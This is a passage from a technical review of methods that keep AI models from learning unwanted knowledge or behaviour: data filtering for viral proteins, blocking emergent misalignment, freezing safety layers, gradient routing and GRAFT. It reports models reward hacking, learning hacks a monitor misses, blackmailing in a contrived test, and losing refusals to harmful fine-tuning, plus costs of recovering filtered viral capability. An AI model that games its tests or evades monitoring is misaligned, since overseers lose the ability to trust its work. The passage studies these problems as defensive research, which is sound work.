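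Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008. The team compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. At 3 billion weights, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others. Filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. From the smallest model to the largest, that correlation rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it.

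These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the damage to sequence prediction in the largest model. For the family that includes influenza, mutation predictions hardly got worse. A developer worried about a particular virus would need to test the model on that virus.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. It required at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the number used in pre-training. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

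Results for small, specialized models may not carry over to language models. Protein models are cheap to train, and most of the removed sequences are in public databases, already in the form training requires. Someone attacking a language model may have to find or write suitable documents first. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

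Larger protein models needed more fine-tuning tokens to recover, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models needed slightly fewer as they grew, from 130,000 tokens at 113 million weights to 100,000 at one billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the fine-tuning required could become a real obstacle for much larger protein models. However, they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they stopped at 150,000 steps, while the effect of filtering was still growing. The original models were trained for 500,000 steps.

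Fine-tuning may not always be necessary. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple classifiers trained on a filtered model's internal representations could extract some information relevant to misuse.

### What a classifier misses and discards

Filtering depends on how accurately the hazardous documents are identified. On a labeled test set, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. For every 1,000 hazardous documents, it would miss about 18 and discard about 1,250 harmless ones. Hazardous documents are rarer on the open web, so the harmless share of the discarded text is probably higher there. The second stage is meant to keep some of this harmless text, but it may also let more hazardous documents through.

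The documents that a filter misses can matter because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, and the model picked up basic French from the little French that some of them quoted. When they deliberately added errors to their own labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but that made the models worse at everything. Confinement methods are supposed to cope better with missed examples, through absorption.

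A classifier can also do well in testing and fail on real data. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they compared classifiers on synthetic ones. A large model that followed written instructions about what counts as harmful did best. But when they added it as a second check on real pre-training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions. A smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labeled examples, worked better by itself.

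### A training run for each level of access

A filtered model lacks the removed material for every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wants to offer them a fuller version has to train a second model. One run of O'Brien and colleagues' model took about 15,600 GPU-hours. GRAM produces 16 combinations of subjects from one run. Training a separate model for each combination would take about 250,000 GPU-hours at that rate.

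Rathi and Radford suggest that it would be cheaper to train the filtered model first and then teach a copy the removed material. They expect this to be fairly efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. But both would be fine-tuning the same weights, so the developer's advantage would mostly be having the documents and plenty of computing power.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

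A model can use a fact in its prompt without having learned it in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

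O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats it. The danger is greater if the model can search for papers and combine them in ways the user couldn't. Rathi and Radford also worry that more capable models may learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in the prompt. This ability could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could let only trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material.

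### When there is no document to remove

Filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works much less well for tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. One proposed explanation is that a model sometimes has to be trained on examples of bad behavior to recognize and avoid it.

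A model can also pick up tendencies from examples that don't visibly show them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied fine-tuning a model to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. Removing answers that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait. They traced two of Gemini's traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher. The trait disappeared when they replaced the teacher's answers to certain small sets of prompts with another model's, but not when they dropped those prompts altogether.

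A model may learn to reward hack without training on any unwanted document. The model that Ward and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles learned to cheat from its own attempts, which didn't exist until training began. A developer can discard the attempts that a monitor flags, but a hack that the monitor misses is still rewarded. Chen and colleagues propose removing papers on reward hacking and deception from pre-training, which they hope will make models less able or less inclined to behave this way. They haven't tested the idea, and a model that can edit its own test could still discover that hack by trial and error.

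## Does a blocked behavior find another route during training?

The fairest way to test whether a restriction only moves a behavior is to block something during training and delete nothing afterwards. Most recent experiments of this kind study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

### What emergent misalignment is

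Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to praise dictators and recommend crimes, as Nadaf recounts. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

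According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still contested why training a model on bad advice also changes its behavior on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that bad advice is evidence about its author, so training on it changes the model's representation of who is speaking, which affects its answers on every subject. Another is that some of the weights that help with the narrow task also influence unrelated behavior. Blocking should be easier if a single representation of the speaker is responsible, because a developer then has only one thing to find.

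*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models of more than 200 billion weights. The experiments below use much smaller models, with training data chosen because it produces the effect in them.

### Blocking a persona

In July 2026, Nadaf, an independent researcher, looked for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's internal representation of the speaker before giving the model any bad training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal representations of the answer therefore came from the description. At each of three middle layers, Nadaf kept up to four directions that captured most of this difference.

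Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, using an adapter. In one version, a projection removed the persona directions from every token's representation at those three layers:

h ← h − QQᵀh

Here h is the token's list of 5,120 numbers, and the columns of Q are the blocked directions. The projection restricts what the model can represent during training, but every weight in the adapter could still change. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the model.

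In another version, Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the weight gradient rather than intervening on the representations. This version trained only the two kinds of matrix that add their output to the running representation, so it has its own baseline in the table. A second language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

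| What Nadaf blocked during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers on other subjects | Bad financial advice learned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90% |
| Persona directions in the representations | 0.0% | 0% |
| Random directions in the representations | 27.5% | 89% |
| Nothing, two kinds of matrix trained | 26.7% | 80% |
| Persona directions in the gradient | 26.6% | 82% |
| Everything in the gradient except the persona directions | 11.5% | 51% |

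Blocking the representations still worked with longer training. After a second pass through the data, the blocked model gave misaligned answers 0.02% of the time, compared with 25.3% for the unblocked model. Blocking also worked when Nadaf replaced the financial advice with reckless advice about extreme sports. In the opposite experiment, adding the main persona direction to the original model's representations, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Adding a random direction of the same strength did not have this effect.

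The blocked model also failed to learn the bad financial advice. Nadaf had required in advance that this narrow behavior stay within 5 percentage points of its normal rate, but it fell by 90 points. The block may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, rather than something specific to broad misalignment. The measurements can't distinguish these explanations because both columns of the table come from the same alignment score. Anything that makes the model's answers better on every subject automatically lowers the rate of bad financial advice.

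The random control blocked the same number of directions, but the model uses the persona directions much more than random ones. Blocking other heavily used directions might also disrupt what the model learns, and Nadaf did not test that. These results come from one model and one author, though Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt, who used the same operation on two other model sizes and also saw misalignment fall. But when they pushed a 7-billion-weight model away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They think training compensated for the push.

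### Another route, or the wrong directions?

The gradient projection had no effect, which seems to support the view that training can produce a blocked behavior by another route. Suppose an early layer outputs the number 1, and a later layer multiplies it by 2 and writes the result along the persona direction. If training can't change the 2 but can raise the early layer's output to 3, the persona signal rises from 2 to 6 even though no weight has moved in the blocked direction. Projecting the representation itself would remove the signal whatever its source.

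Nadaf's last experiment in the table also fits this explanation. When the gradient was restricted to the persona directions, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. These directions were therefore enough to produce some of the behavior, although training could also produce it without them when all other directions were available.

But the gradient projection may have blocked the wrong directions. Nadaf took directions that mattered in the model's representations and applied them to the outputs of its weight matrices, where different directions may matter. The projection blocked at most 12 of 5,120 dimensions. In three models that other researchers had made misaligned, these directions accounted for about 0.3% of the weight change, close to the 0.2% expected on average from 12 random directions. Subtracting that part of the change did not selectively reduce the misalignment.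 If training barely uses these directions when they are available, blocking them can't show whether it would find another route.

Nadaf chose a second set of directions from the weights. The three misaligned models had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, and Nadaf identified eight output directions that their weight changes shared. In a new fine-tuning run without a block, 17.1% of the change in the adapter's output weights lay along these directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Projecting these directions out of the gradient reduced the share to 0.08%. Nadaf measured this in the saved weights because the Adam optimizer can partly undo a gradient projection. The earlier test used the same operation, so Adam is unlikely to be the reason that test's block had no effect.

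Blocking these eight directions had a small effect. Nadaf measured it with a log-probability margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, averaged over 195 pairs. Blocking the shared directions lowered the margin by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for eight random directions. The fine-tuning that produced the three misaligned models had raised the margin by about 30. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, but Nadaf did not measure this rate for the random version. The statistical evidence is also weak. The reduction in the margin has a one-sided p-value of 0.033 if each pair counts separately and 0.052 if pairs that share a question count together, and Nadaf trained each version only once.

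The block also had an unwanted effect on a separate set of prompts, such as writing a villain's dialogue. The margin in favor of a capable in-character answer over a refusal fell from 9.31 to 3.50. When random directions were blocked instead, the margin was 9.56.

This second test is better evidence for rerouting, because it blocked directions that training had used heavily and the model still became almost as misaligned. But even without the block, about 83% of the weight change was along other directions, and that part may already have produced most of the misalignment. Experiments with image classifiers showed that a direction can account for much of the training without contributing much to what the network learns.

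### Blocking features with a penalty

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) worked mainly with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 chat model and a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's representation into many features, each intended to capture one recognizable pattern. The autoencoder for layer 20 of 32 had about 131,000 features.

To find the features behind emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on wrong financial advice, compared it with the original on 44 prompts, and shortlisted the 500 features whose average activity had changed most. They then tested whether pushing a feature in its misaligned direction made the original model misbehave, and whether pushing it the other way made the misaligned copy behave better. They kept the 20 features that produced both effects most reliably.

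Next they fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty on changes in those features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, current activity − original activity)²

If the original activity was 0.2 and training raises it to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09. If training lowers it to 0.1, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the two activities switch places. The training loss becomes

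usual loss + λ × average total penalty

where λ sets the strength of the block.

After one pass through the financial data without a penalty, 40% of the model's answers on unrelated subjects were misaligned. The rate was 21% with the penalty weight λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing all layers after the 20th reduced the rate similarly, from 38% to 3%, with almost no increase in incoherence.

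Penalizing the same 20 features also worked when the training data was bad advice on other subjects or code with security flaws. Across six domains, the penalty cut misalignment by up to 95% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. A setting that cut misalignment by 93% reduced the narrow bad behavior by only about 4%. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect. Unlike Nadaf's projection, the penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment while still allowing the model to learn its narrow task. This counts against the idea that training always finds another route right away.

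### Misalignment returns with more training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training beyond one pass, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, it reached about 32% after two passes. The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again. They tested three explanations:

- The features might have changed meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer applied to the right patterns. The autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's representations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
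- Later layers might have learned to produce the misalignment by themselves. But it still returned when the team froze every layer after the 20th.
- The model might have used other directions in the representations at layer 20 or earlier. The team replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 representation with the original model's for each token as it generated an answer. Misaligned answers disappeared, although the later layers had not changed.

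The last result indicates that the signal for misalignment was already present by layer 20. The team repeated its search on the newly misaligned model and found other features that could both produce and reduce misalignment. Their average effect was about 60% of the original features'. Blocking a larger set of features that included some from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout longer training.

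This is good evidence of rerouting. The researchers had shown that the blocked features affected the behavior, they confirmed that the features stayed blocked, and they found other features that could have a similar effect. The larger block is less conclusive. It covered 100 features instead of 20, and in other tests larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, whichever models the features came from, so its success doesn't prove that training had rerouted through the new features. Nadaf cites a similar failure in another team's work, where penalizing the direction of an unwanted trait during training led the model to express the trait along other directions.

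The delay can still help a developer who decides when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the narrow task before they become misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. A penalty that delays misalignment further would give the developer more time to finish useful training.

### Earlier evidence from freezing and pruning

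Researchers studying refusals had seen signs of rerouting earlier. In this work, the unwanted behavior is answering harmful requests. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) scored each weight by multiplying its size by the slope of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The researchers selected weights that scored high on refusals of harmful requests but not on ordinary instructions. Deleting these weights, fewer than 3% of the total in a Llama 2 chat model, raised its rate of complying with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while most of its general ability remained.

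Freezing such weights during fine-tuning protected the refusals much less well. After training on 100 examples, the model complied 94% of the time with no freezing and 89% with 67% frozen, the largest freeze. With ten examples, the rates were 53% and 23%. The examples were harmless instructions, so the refusals weakened without anyone trying to remove them. The team proposed alternative pathways as the explanation but did not trace them.

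Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied where a removed concept reappears. They trained small language models to recognize names in text, ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, the score for recognizing names of all kinds fell from 0.94 to 0.03. Two passes of retraining brought it back to 0.92. After retraining, neurons in earlier layers responded strongly to place names, and many of the neurons that came to respond to place names had previously responded to related words.

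This experiment shows that a network can rebuild a concept in new places, but the retraining data taught that concept directly. The method for selecting neurons was also unreliable in at least one model, DistilGPT2, where removing random neurons did more damage than removing the ones that supposedly represented place names. That model may have recovered quickly partly because it had not lost much.

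### Freezing "safety layers"

A 2025 defense called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning freezes a block of middle layers that helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In reported tests, refusals largely survived fine-tuning that destroyed them in a model with no frozen layers. The tests used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. They did not include an attacker who knew which layers were frozen.

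Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then copied the original model's representation into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, to find the earliest layer where copying restored at least half as many refusals as it did at the last layer. In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, this was layer 15.

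The team then froze layers 0 to 17, more than half of that model, and repeated the attack with 100 examples. Refusals fell from at least 92% to no more than 1%, about as low as without the freeze. Copying now restored refusals at a different layer, 27 or 28. Refusals also fell almost to zero in the other five models. Freezing the layers that the earlier defense had recommended for the four models it covered still let refusals fall to between 0% and 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere protected the models about as well.

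The damage moved to later layers partly because of how the experiment works. The frozen layers are identical in the original and the attacked model, so copying a representation from one model to the other at those layers can't restore anything, and any damage had to appear above layer 17. It is more informative that the attack succeeded almost completely in the remaining 14 layers, even though refusals had not first been lost there.

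Counting only refusals understates how useful the freeze was. In all six models, a separate safety classifier judged fewer answers unsafe with the freeze, while freezing the same number of other layers had almost no such effect. The share of answers that the classifier judged safe but that were not plain refusals rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing also helped when the training data contained few harmful examples. The Llama model kept most of its refusals after training on ten harmful examples, but they collapsed with 25. When 5% of a mixed dataset was harmful, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned its new task. At 15%, it refused 8–14%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could freeze weights to protect against accidental contamination, but a customer who wanted to remove refusals could add more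 harmful examples.

### Correcting the update after training

*Safe LoRA* (2024) instead corrects an adapter after training. According to *SafeMERGE* (2025), the method compares a chat model with its base model to find the weight directions associated with safety training. If an adapter's update in some layer differs from those directions by more than a threshold the developer chooses, Safe LoRA projects the update onto them.

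The *Safe LoRA* experiments used two Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The method reduced harmful behavior while preserving performance on the new task, even when some or all of the training examples were malicious. Correcting the adapter after training helps because training does not react to a projection that hasn't happened yet. But an attacker who knows about the projection can train an adapter whose harmful behavior remains after it.

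Lee and colleagues tested a repair related to Safe LoRA. Their repair removes the two directions that account for most of the adapter's change to each weight matrix. It restored refusals in four models after short fine-tuning of their attention layers. In further tests on Llama 3.1, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker defeated it by spreading the adapter's change over more directions. A defense that works against ordinary fine-tuning may therefore fail against someone who knows how it works.

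### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

To tell rerouting from a badly chosen block, researchers need to know whether the blocked directions would have produced the behavior if training had been free to use them. They could find out in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model without a block and save the change in its weights. Subtract the part of that change that lies along the candidate directions, and check how far the behavior falls. For comparison, subtract an equally large part along other directions.
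2. If the behavior falls much more with the candidate directions, start again from the original model, with the same data in the same order, and block them. Apply the block to the optimizer's final steps, and confirm from the saved weights that nothing moved along those directions.
3. Test the behavior throughout training, well past the point where the model has learned its narrow task. Measure the narrow task on a separate scale, so that losing it can't pass for a success.
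4. If the behavior appears anyway, subtract parts of the new weight change to find which directions now produce it.

If subtracting the candidate directions in step 1 makes little difference, they were a poor choice. If it makes a large difference but the behavior still forms in the blocked run, the model has learned it through another route. Step 4 would then locate that route, and blocking the directions it uses too would show how many other routes remain.

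Nadaf tried a version of step 1 with the persona directions that had been projected out of the gradient, but subtracting them from finished models did not selectively reduce misalignment. Nadaf has not yet tried this with the eight shared weight directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu came closest to carrying out the full sequence, but they tested features in the representations rather than directions in the weights.

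To choose better weight directions, Nadaf also suggests calculating how each weight affects the persona signal inside the model, which takes one backward pass per test question. Blocking the resulting directions would stop changes that strengthen the signal at the start of training, including those that act through earlier layers. The directions would still need updating as the weights change.

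## Does confinement hold when some bad examples are unlabeled?

A developer who could label every unwanted document would have little need for confinement, because leaving those documents out of training is simpler and avoids having to delete part of the model afterwards. Apart from the option of giving trusted users a fuller model, the case for confinement over filtering rests on incomplete labels. Even O'Brien and colleagues' broad keyword list missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in a test set. Filtered and confined models both train on the missed documents, so confinement is worth the trouble only if a confined model, after the deletion, retains less from them than a filtered model does.

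Cloud and colleagues argued in 2024 that absorption reduces how much of the behavior survives. In their account, once labeled examples have shaped the forget part, that part also reduces the model's errors on related unlabeled examples, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

### Absorption in the two-weight model

Let w1 be the retain part and w2 the forget part, both starting at 0. Labeled examples of the behavior update only w2, while a fraction q of the examples is unlabeled and updates both weights. The arithmetic is the same as for GRAM's core, except that how often w1 updates depends on the classifier's mistakes rather than the developer's choice. With a small learning rate, w1 moves q times as far as w2, so it reaches q/(1 + q) when the weights sum to 1. For q = 0.2 this is 0.17, so after the developer deletes w2, the model outputs 0.17 instead of 1.

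If the developer instead filters out the labeled examples and trains on the unlabeled fifth, learning takes five times as long. But each example still produces an error until the weights sum to 1, so the model eventually learns the whole behavior, and there is no separate part of the model to delete.

The same unlabeled examples update w1 under both confinement and filtering. Confinement does better because the labeled examples train w2, which soon removes most of the error, so later unlabeled examples change w1 little. At the start of training, however, before w2 has learned anything, an unlabeled example changes w1 as much as it would under filtering. The benefit also shrinks as fewer examples are labeled. A third of the behavior remains after the deletion when half the examples are unlabeled, and half remains when none are labeled.

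Confinement could work better in real networks than in the two-weight model, where an unlabeled example always moves both weights equally. In a network with several layers, the gradient for a unit's incoming weight is proportional to its outgoing weight. If labeled examples have raised a forget unit's outgoing weight to 0.8 while a retain unit's is still 0.1, an unlabeled example changes the forget unit's incoming weight eight times as much. The forget part then receives most of the update, in addition to reducing the error.

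Real networks could also do worse, because the derivation assumes that the labeled and unlabeled examples teach the same thing. If the classifier misses every bad example of one kind, and that kind has nothing in common with the kinds it catches, then training on the labeled examples doesn't reduce the error on the missed kind. Both parts learn it equally, and half of it remains. An experiment that removes labels at random is therefore an easier test of confinement than one where the classifier misses a whole kind of bad example.

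### Hiding labels at random

Cloud and colleagues ran the first tests on a language model, using children's stories about trees and their three-step removal method, Expand, Route, Ablate. They hid some of the labels at random and treated the unlabeled tree stories as ordinary ones. They also tested filtering, RMU and a version of DEMix with the same incomplete labels. The DEMix version sent labeled tree stories through one expert and everything else through another.

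Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on tree stories more than any other method whenever labels were missing, including retraining from scratch on filtered data. Its loss was still the highest after the team fine-tuned each model on 64 tree stories. However, the routed model also became worse at other stories, especially when the team routed more text, so part of the higher loss may reflect a weaker model overall.

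DEMix failed completely unless every tree story had a label. Removing its forget expert made the model better at tree stories. The retain expert had trained on the unlabeled tree stories and a much larger set of ordinary stories, while the forget expert had trained only on the labeled tree stories. Absorption couldn't help, because the forget expert never ran on unlabeled text.

### Measuring leakage

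Shilov and colleagues measured how much a retain part learns from the examples a classifier misses. They translated children's stories into Spanish, trained a model with 64 million weights on both languages, and tried to remove Spanish with SGTM, their version of gradient routing. They knew the language of every story, so they could choose exactly how much of the Spanish text to leave unlabeled.

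When just 1% of the Spanish text was unlabeled and got past the filter, the filtered model was clearly better at Spanish than a model trained on no Spanish. With the same 1% unlabeled, the SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as the model trained on none. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, about as good as that model's after 80% of its training.

To put a number on this, the team defined leakage in terms of ordinary training. They trained a series of normal models on all the English text plus different amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. For any SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish text would have produced the same loss in a normal model. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabeled Spanish text:

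leakage = equivalent tokens in ordinary training / unlabeled forget tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its loss matched that of a normal model trained on 965,000. The leakage is the ratio of these two counts, about 0.7%. Filtering always has a leakage of 100%, because a filtered model learns from missed text in the ordinary way. For the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled.

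The 0.7% leakage is a ratio of training tokens, 965,000 to 144 million, and not the share of its Spanish that the model kept. Models learn fastest from the first text they see in a new language, so they learn far more than 0.7% as much from 965,000 tokens as from 144 million. The 0.7% is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.17 from the two-weight model, which is a share of the behavior itself.

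True leakage may also be higher than the reported figure. Shilov and colleagues left out the token-score adjustment from their Wikipedia experiment to make models of different sizes easier to compare. Without it, the deletion may have raised the loss by more than the lost knowledge would explain.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If this continued, confinement would become more reliable in larger models. Filtering might need better classifiers, because data-poisoning research cited by Shilov and colleagues found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. But the leakage trend comes from an eightfold range of very small models, which is a weak basis for predicting how models thousands of times larger will behave.

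Spanish is also easy to separate from English, and the labels were missing at random. The Wikipedia experiment is a more realistic test of missed examples because biology facts remained in articles about other subjects. SGTM still removed slightly more biology than filtering did in that experiment.

### Where the gradients go

If absorption works as described, unlabeled Spanish text should mainly change the forget part. To test this, Shilov and colleagues gave a trained SGTM model new stories in both languages, without any masks, and calculated how much each story would change each part relative to the size of that part's weights.

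Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the forget part than in the retain part. Their gradients in the forget part were also much larger than those from English stories, but in the retain part they were only slightly smaller. If only gradient size mattered, the retain part would learn a good deal of Spanish from unlabeled text, but leakage was low. The researchers suggest that gradient direction also matters, and they left that question for later work.

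The model in this test had trained with perfect labels, so its two parts were already specialized. The test shows what such a model would do with unlabeled text, but not whether the parts would specialize as well if labels were missing from the start.

### GRAM with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with real technical text. They tried to keep a model with 400 million weights from learning virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. They removed the labels from a random half of its training data. On unlabeled text, GRAM switched on the core and all four modules and let every weight update. Filtering and the LoRA method treated unlabeled text as general text.

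They scored the results with the compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached that loss after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio is easier to interpret than the loss because lowering the loss by a fixed amount takes much more training late in a run than early on. A low ratio is good for subjects the developer wants to remove.

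| Method, with half the labels missing | Removed subjects (lower is better) | General text (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, modules deleted | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA adapters, removed | 0.85 | 0.99 |

These are averages over three training runs, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.01 for the removed subjects. The difference on general text is small, so overall weakness in the model can't explain most of the gap between 0.60 and 0.85.

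GRAM's core also trained on more of the unwanted text than the filtered model, which trained only on the unlabeled half. The core trained on that half and on about half of the labeled batches, because the team had set GRAM to share some of this learning. The core must therefore have learned less from each batch than the filtered model did, as expected under absorption. Roland and colleagues offer absorption as their explanation but haven't tested it directly.

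In the experiments with complete labels, each module was a tenth of the size of an ordinary MLP. To get good performance with half the labels, the team had to shrink each module to 1.25% of the size of an ordinary MLP and make the core slightly smaller. A developer who doesn't know which labels are missing may struggle to choose these sizes.

### Training an agent that can tell when it is watched

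Missing labels cause a different problem in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training examples. If the developer penalizes or drops the attempts that a monitor flags, the model can learn to prefer a kind of cheating that the monitor misses.

Cloud and colleagues built a small version of this situation in 2024, using the grid where an agent walks to "diamond" and "ghost" squares. The training program could distinguish the two kinds of square only when they were under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. The team first rewarded the agent for reaching any of these squares except ghosts under oversight. The agent learned to avoid those ghosts and to head for nearby ghosts that were not under oversight.

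With gradient routing, an episode that ended on a square under oversight updated only the module for that kind of square, while other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used only the module for diamond squares. With 5% of squares under oversight, this agent did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. Training only on the episodes that ended under oversight didn't work, however long training lasted. An agent trained on a similarly reduced number of episodes did eventually learn when every final square was identified, so a shortage of episodes wasn't the cause. However, the network had only 273,000 weights, and the task was very simple.

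### How GRAFT updates two adapters

GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), published by Ward and colleagues in October 2026, applies the same idea to language models. It freezes a trained model and adds two small MLPs of equal size to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. In Qwen3-8B, the adapters increased the number of weights by 0.7%. Both adapters output zero at first, so adding them doesn't change the model's behavior.

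The monitor decides only which adapter learns from an attempt. It never changes the reward.

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Main task, flagged as a hack | Both | None | Doubled |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Normal | None |

Doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't get. Without doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks about half as fast as unflagged ones. The monitor would then act as a mild penalty, and training would favor hacks that the monitor can't detect.

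GRAFT makes two further changes to keep the monitor from interfering in less obvious ways. The first is to how attempts are scored. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. It makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks with a reward of 1, an honest success with a reward of 1, and an honest failure with a reward of 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest attempts score +0.25 and −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from these two, so the negative score outweighs the positive one. GRAFT averages over the unflagged attempts only, which gives 0.5, so the honest attempts score +0.5 and −0.5 and balance out.

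The other change is to the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size. This can cancel a mask's effect on the size of the updates, much as it can undo a projection. Suppose every attempt produces a gradient of 1 in both adapters and the monitor flags half of the attempts. After masking and doubling, the average gradient is 0.5 in the retain adapter and 1.5 in the forget adapter. Ordinary Adam would divide each by roughly its own size and take a step of 1 in both. GRAFT estimates the size from the gradients before masking and doubling, which is 1, so the steps are 0.5 and 1.5, as intended. Their total is the same as in ordinary training.

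The anchor task trains the retain adapter to work alone, because the developer will deploy it that way. The task should resemble the main task but offer no opportunity to hack.

Two LoRA adapters worked less well in this role. When both modify the same weight matrix, the model uses only their sum, so an unflagged attempt tends to push them in similar directions. If the adapters could represent any matrix, their gradients would be identical. Separate MLPs have their own internal units and can specialize more easily. However, Roland and colleagues found little difference between MLPs and LoRA adapters when they used GRAM with complete labels.

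### Arithmetic puzzles with a blind spot

In the main experiment, Ward and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of numbers and a target, and asked for an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The model also received the code that would test its answer, and had to return both the answer and the test. It earned full reward if its answer passed the test it returned. This allowed three main hacks: replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number must be used once, or swapping in an easier puzzle.

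The anchor task used programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on examples that included hacking so that it would try to hack more consistently. It then hacked on 4.7% of attempts. The monitor caught every hack that replaced the test and none of the others.

| Training | Attempts with any kind of hack |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
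| Penalty for flagged hacks | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The penalty stopped the model from replacing the test, which the monitor could detect. But the model learned to delete the rule about using each number once, which the monitor missed, so a developer relying on that monitor would see no hacks. When the researchers picked the best ordinary model using only the information such a developer would have, they chose one that hacked on 28% of attempts.

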